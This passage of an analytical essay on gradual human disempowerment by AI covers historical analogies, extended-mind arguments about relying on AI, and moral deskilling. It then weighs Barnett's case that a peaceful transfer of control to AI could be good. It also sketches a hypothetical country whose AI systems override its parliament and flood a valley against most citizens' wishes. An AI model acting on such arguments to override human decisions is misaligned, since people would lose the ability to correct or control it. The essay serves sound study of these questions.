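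The replacement of horses by engines is a good model of falling economic value but a poor model of lost control. Horses had no votes, property or say in their own breeding before the engine, so they had no collective control to lose. They also owned none of the tractors, whereas some people would own the AI. Much of the decline in their numbers happened because farmers stopped breeding replacements. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, and even at the later peak the share was below half.

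Lowenstein argues that AI with goals of its own would have strong economic reasons to take the resources humans need, even if it meant them no harm. He notes that people are fond of horses and still keep some, but weren't fond enough to set aside huge areas for growing feed. He concludes that sufficiently powerful AI would very likely be deadly and wants governments to consider slowing or halting its development. The history supports the first premise of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that being needed is a form of protection and can end, but it doesn't support a claim as strong as Lowenstein's "very likely".

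One reader of the essay joked that the Amish are an aligned superintelligence from a horse's point of view. Many Amish communities restrict tractors and still farm with horses, so a group can keep an older way of working if it accepts the disadvantages. It helps that the Amish live in a country that protects them and does not try to take their land.

### Foragers after farming

Hanson and Garfinkel have both compared AI with the spread of farming, in which farming societies displaced foraging ones. Hanson divides history into periods by how fast the human economy grew. It doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and has doubled roughly every fifteen years since industry began. He thinks growth could speed up like this again, but he has stressed that in the earlier accelerations, large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly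 exterminated the rest.

This is less reassuring about foragers than it sounds, because the first farmers in much of Europe were newcomers, and the foragers there mostly didn't share in the growth. Hanson's claim about speed is better supported, since farming took thousands of years to cross the continent.

Garfinkel instead argues that technology changed which societies could survive and spread, and that their values largely followed. He doesn't think people took up farming because they had become keener on hierarchy, slavery or staying in one place. On this view, foragers lost control of the future without being conquered by a more intelligent species, or by anyone in particular, because the fastest-growing societies determined the conditions everyone else lived under. This resembles gradual disempowerment much more closely than the gorilla problem does. It also suggests that people may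 have had little collective control over long-run change to begin with, in which case AI would take away less than the disempowerment argument implies.

Garfinkel thinks the outcome with AI could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the foragers'. Farmers had human bodies and needed the same food, sleep and company as foragers, which limited how strange their societies could become, and he thinks AI needn't be limited in this way. Hanson sees less reason to single AI out, because human values already vary widely and he expects AI systems to work in roles close to those people hold now, at least at first.

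### When the revolution is only technological

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that the largest technological revolutions harmed most of the people who lived through their early stages. Farming fed more people but worsened their health for thousands of years. Industry brought crowding, pollution and dangerous work, and death rates rose in the growing towns of nineteenth-century Britain, especially among children. The paper is responding to people who reject all these comparisons on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology and ordinary technologies have made life better.

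The essay's evidence is uneven. It states that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. That figure is far too high, because much manufacturing still took place in homes and small workshops. Further examples come from a list ChatGPT gave in reply to a question that the essay itself describes as leading. The essay also acknowledges that vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration helped people almost immediately, but its explanation for why these were different is plausible. An invention that directly meets a need tends to do good at once, whereas one that changes production or coordination mostly benefits people who are already powerful, and others may wait a long time for their share.

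AI seems to belong in both groups, since it may help cure diseases and also changes who does the work. The essay gives two-to-one odds that, even if advanced AI has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree it did more harm than good for a time. It also speculates that these bad periods are getting shorter, from about 10,000 years for farming to about 100 for industry, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

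The agricultural and industrial revolutions provide a real but small warning about harm during the transition to advanced AI. They provide almost no evidence about a permanent loss of control, because neither showed what happens to people when nobody needs them.

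## Would losing skills or control to AI be bad in itself?

Losing a skill to AI would usually not be bad in itself, as long as the tool kept working and served the person who relied on it. Losing moral judgment would be worse, because people need it to tell whether relying on AI is good for them. People disagree more about collective control. Some would accept losing it if everyone stayed rich and safe, while others doubt that anyone could count on wealth and safety without it.

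A loss is bad in itself if it would be bad even when nothing else went wrong. A radiologist who can no longer read scans without AI puts her patients at risk during an outage, but that harm depends on the outage. If the software never failed, it is less obvious how losing the skill would be bad for her or her patients.

### Minds that include their tools

People have lost skills to tools and specialists before, which made them more dependent but also let them do far more. Few people who cook every day could light a fire without matches or a lighter, and hardly anyone thinks less of them for it. Once people could write, they no longer had to memorise laws and family histories, and a surgeon today can hire a roofer instead of mending her own roof.

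Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, go further and argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button, so players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that this is thinking just because it happens partly outside the skull.

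Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory.

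If they are right, someone who hands a skill to a tool may still have it. Researchers who took chatbots away from students before testing them would have tested only part of each student's mind, as if Otto had to sit an exam without his notebook. (Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people carry everywhere are of interest in their own right, so these tests still measure something important.)

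Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* quotes him as writing in 2025 that the brain is "unconcerned about where and how things get done".

### A chatbot is not a notebook

This defence applies only to certain tools. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark lists three conditions: the user has the tool reliably available and typically consults it, more or less automatically believes what it provides, and can easily get the information when she needs it. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a book on a shelf at home doesn't. Neither does searching Google on a phone, because people don't automatically believe what they find there.

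Otto owns his notebook, but a company owns the chatbot and can raise its price, change how it behaves or withdraw it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who disrupts a system that people reason with needs a justification proportionate to what those people would lose. Clark and Chalmers had earlier suggested that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. These arguments might give users a moral claim against a company that withdrew their chatbot, but the users would still have to think without it until they had a replacement.

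Chatbots make enough mistakes that a sensible user checks their answers, so she doesn't meet Clark's condition of trusting the tool as Otto trusts his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". A user who never checks does meet the condition, but she also has the most to lose from a wrong answer. The defence would therefore work much better for an AI that was as dependable as a good memory.

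Clark's conditions don't mention whose interests the tool serves. This hardly matters for a notebook, which contains only what Otto chose to write in it. But *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that such conditions assume an environment that generates nothing itself, whereas generative AI contributes ideas. The paper compares generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. A person presumably has to keep some control over a thought for it to remain hers.

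A tool can also work against its user. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett use the title term for things that change the mental demands of a task in ways that harm the person doing it and benefit someone else. Their main example is electronic gambling machines. A confusing calendar isn't hostile, because nobody gains from its faults. An assistant whose developer had tuned it to keep lonely people talking would be hostile if the conversations harmed them and the developer profited. Such a tool could still be always available and completely trusted, so a good defence of dependence also has to require that the tool serve its user's interests.

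Clark seems to recognise that people need to be selective about which thinking they hand over to AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), his work on generative AI calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that help people make that choice. But those habits take judgment, so people couldn't safely hand over all of their judgment.

### Skills worth keeping

Suppose an AI never failed, cost nothing and served only its user. A person who relied on it for directions would probably lose very little. If it composed and played music so well that she never learned the piano, she would miss the experience of playing, which listening can't replace. Some skills are worth having for this reason even when a machine does the job better. But AI doesn't have to take them away, as people still enjoy chess decades after computers became better at it. She might also get as much satisfaction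 from gardening, so being good at something may matter more than playing the piano in particular.

If someone let an AI decide whether to forgive her brother, the forgiveness would hardly be hers, even if the AI chose well. Vallor (2014) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that moral skills are prerequisites for practical wisdom and good character, and that new technology could erode them. Green attributes this erosion to a lack of experience and practice in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*. For example, a manager who lets software decide whom to dismiss never has to weigh an employee's ten years of service against his poor results, or tell him why he is losing his job.

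Vallor doesn't consider this inevitable. She thinks the same technologies could strengthen people's moral skills, though market and cultural forces don't currently favour that. In a later chapter, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she predicts that machine expertise, "or the semblance of it", will look increasingly attractive as a substitute for human wisdom at work.

Researchers have not yet shown that moral skill fades in this way. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, describes the technology as too new for long-term studies and proposes experiments to test the empirical claims. People might also keep practising moral skills outside work, where they still decide for themselves how to treat their friends.

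If moral skill does fade, people may find it hard to notice. Someone misled by a faulty navigation app finds out on reaching the wrong street, but recognizing bad moral advice takes moral judgment. This is the best reason to treat moral judgment differently from other skills, and it applies even to people who care only about results.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) claim that machines can't take over this judgment at all. A military system might correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets and still miss a reason not to attack them. They argue that people can notice such reasons without following rules that a programmer could write down. But modern AI mostly learns from examples rather than written rules, so it might acquire a skill that nobody can put into words. Their argument is stronger as advice for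 the present, when users often can't tell how a system reached its answer but still have to judge whether to act on it.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, accept much of the case for dependence but share the worry about judgment. They regard AI as a potential part of the self and agree that people have always moved mental work into tools, often becoming more specialised rather than less able. They object to "unstructured delegation", in which AI takes over evaluation and people adopt no new role. They want AI to justify its claims, signal its uncertainty and draw on diverse sources, while people keep responsibility for goals and values. Under their proposal, the manager could let software summarise her employees' records, but she would question its reasoning and make the decision herself.

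This division of labour is sensible because it lets people give up skills that are only means to an end and keep the ones they use to choose their ends. But it may be difficult to maintain. The paper itself argues that AI influences what people notice before they deliberate. If the summary leaves out the employee's sick child, the manager may never think to ask about it, however carefully she questions the rest.

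### Two meanings of disempowerment

The case for accepting a loss of collective control comes mainly from Matthew Barnett, who argued in the exchange about Neanderthals that AI would usually do better by trading with people than by fighting them. In the discussion under Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), he complained that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living and are generally treated well. In the other, they are permanently poor and oppressed. Barnett considers the first acceptable and more or less what will happen by default, and he thinks the second would be much worse but is less likely.

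The first future is coherent, since people can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Barnett objects that someone can prove that one of the two futures will happen, call it disempowerment, and let readers assume it is the terrible one. Leonard Dung, the philosopher whose paper Leong had shared, agreed that he could have defined the term more clearly. He had mainly meant oppression or extinction, though he thought either future would be significant.

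Barnett's distinction is useful, but it concerns income and treatment and doesn't address who makes the decisions. People with 1% of the world's income might still elect the governments that write its laws, or they might have no say in anything. Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about the second situation, which could arise even if people live very well.

### Could a peaceful decline be good?

Barnett doesn't think even that would necessarily be bad. Replying to Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, he argued that a gradual and peaceful decline in human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Like Millidge, he compared people to the aristocrats of the industrial revolution, but he stressed that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off and that most other people gained. Similarly, people and AI systems with different goals could both benefit from trading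 with each other.

This assumes that AI systems can benefit in a way that matters morally. Barnett thinks they may well be able to, and argues that a line between minds that can feel and minds that can't is more defensible than one between brains and computers. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he would be happy to give AI some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values. He calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial perspective.

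If AI systems feel nothing, only people could gain from the transfer, and the comparison with aristocrats would be much weaker. If they do feel, their interests would matter, but that wouldn't settle who should rule. Someone can care equally about the citizens of a large country and a small one and still think the small one should govern itself. Most of the AI systems in question also don't exist yet, so people can choose whether to create them, a choice the aristocrats didn't have. A duty to treat AI systems well once they exist doesn't obviously imply a duty to create so many that people lose control.

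The most practical objection is that people without power would depend on the goodwill of whoever had it. Ian Turner, another participant in the 2025 discussion, asked what people could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better, and what "lawfully" would mean once people had also lost influence over the law. Barnett answered that people could live on property and investments, as retired people do. He added that any individual today is far weaker than everyone else combined but doesn't live in fear, because the law protects them.

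Turner wasn't persuaded, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett's comparison with an individual does seem too optimistic. Most people who could rob a pensioner expect to grow old themselves, and would be less safe if the law stopped protecting the weak. AI systems would never become human, so they might be able to abolish people's rights without endangering their own. People would be safer if AI systems relied on the same courts and property laws to deal with one another, and couldn't easily exclude humans from their protection.

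The decline might also stop being peaceful. In the 2024 discussion, Wei Dai pointed out that each side will refuse a settlement worse than what it expects to get by fighting. If AI systems were 99% sure of winning a war and people thought their chance was 50%, the two sides would together demand 149% of the total. Both would accept a deal only if they expected the war to destroy about a third of everything. Barnett said this generally made sense to him.

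The objection about permanence would still apply even if the systems' goodwill lasted. People have sometimes corrected their moral mistakes, as when they abolished slavery. If the systems in charge had a 1% chance each decade of starting to neglect people, the chance of this happening at least once in 500 years would be about 39%. People who could still intervene might put things right after a bad decade, but if they had lost control for good, they would have to live with the mistake unless the systems corrected it.

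### A rich country that can't overrule its machines

Imagine a country where AI systems run the economy, the courts and the public services. Everyone has a comfortable income, excellent medical care and plenty of free time. Parliament still meets, but if it votes against something the systems have decided, nothing changes, because nobody could carry out its decision without them. The systems decide to flood a valley for a reservoir to cool new data centres. Nine in ten citizens object, but the systems flood it anyway and give every resident of the valley a better house elsewhere.

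Barnett could reply that the residents are better off than before, and that governments already move people to build reservoirs. If the data centres run millions of conscious AI systems, moving a few thousand people may be a small harm by comparison. His critics could answer that citizens of a democracy can usually elect someone to reverse a decision if nine in ten of them care enough about it. The citizens of the imagined country have no way to reverse this one, and they would be just as powerless if the systems next offered worse houses or no houses at all.

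The two sides disagree about several things at once:

| Question | Facts or values? |
|---|---|
| Will the systems go on treating people well? | Facts |
| Are the systems conscious? | Mostly facts, though perhaps nobody can establish them |
| If they are, do their interests count as much as people's? | Values |
| Is it bad to have no say in a decision that makes you better off? | Values |
| How much prosperity is it worth giving up to keep the power to overrule them? | Both |

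Much of the public argument is about the first question. Mowshowitz thinks people are unlikely to survive for long after handing power to AI, whereas Barnett expects them to live well. Both would consider the outcome Mowshowitz predicts a disaster, so if that forecast is correct, they have little left to disagree about. The moral questions are decisive only if Barnett is right about the facts, because only then would people live in a country like the imagined one.

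Citizens who are unsure about all this have a reason to keep the power to overrule AI systems for now, since they could give it up later but might never get it back. The reason is weaker if keeping that power does harm, for example by delaying medical treatments or letting people mistreat AI systems that can suffer. A country could reduce the second harm by giving such systems legal protection while its citizens kept the right to change the law. This would transfer far less power than Barnett is willing to accept.
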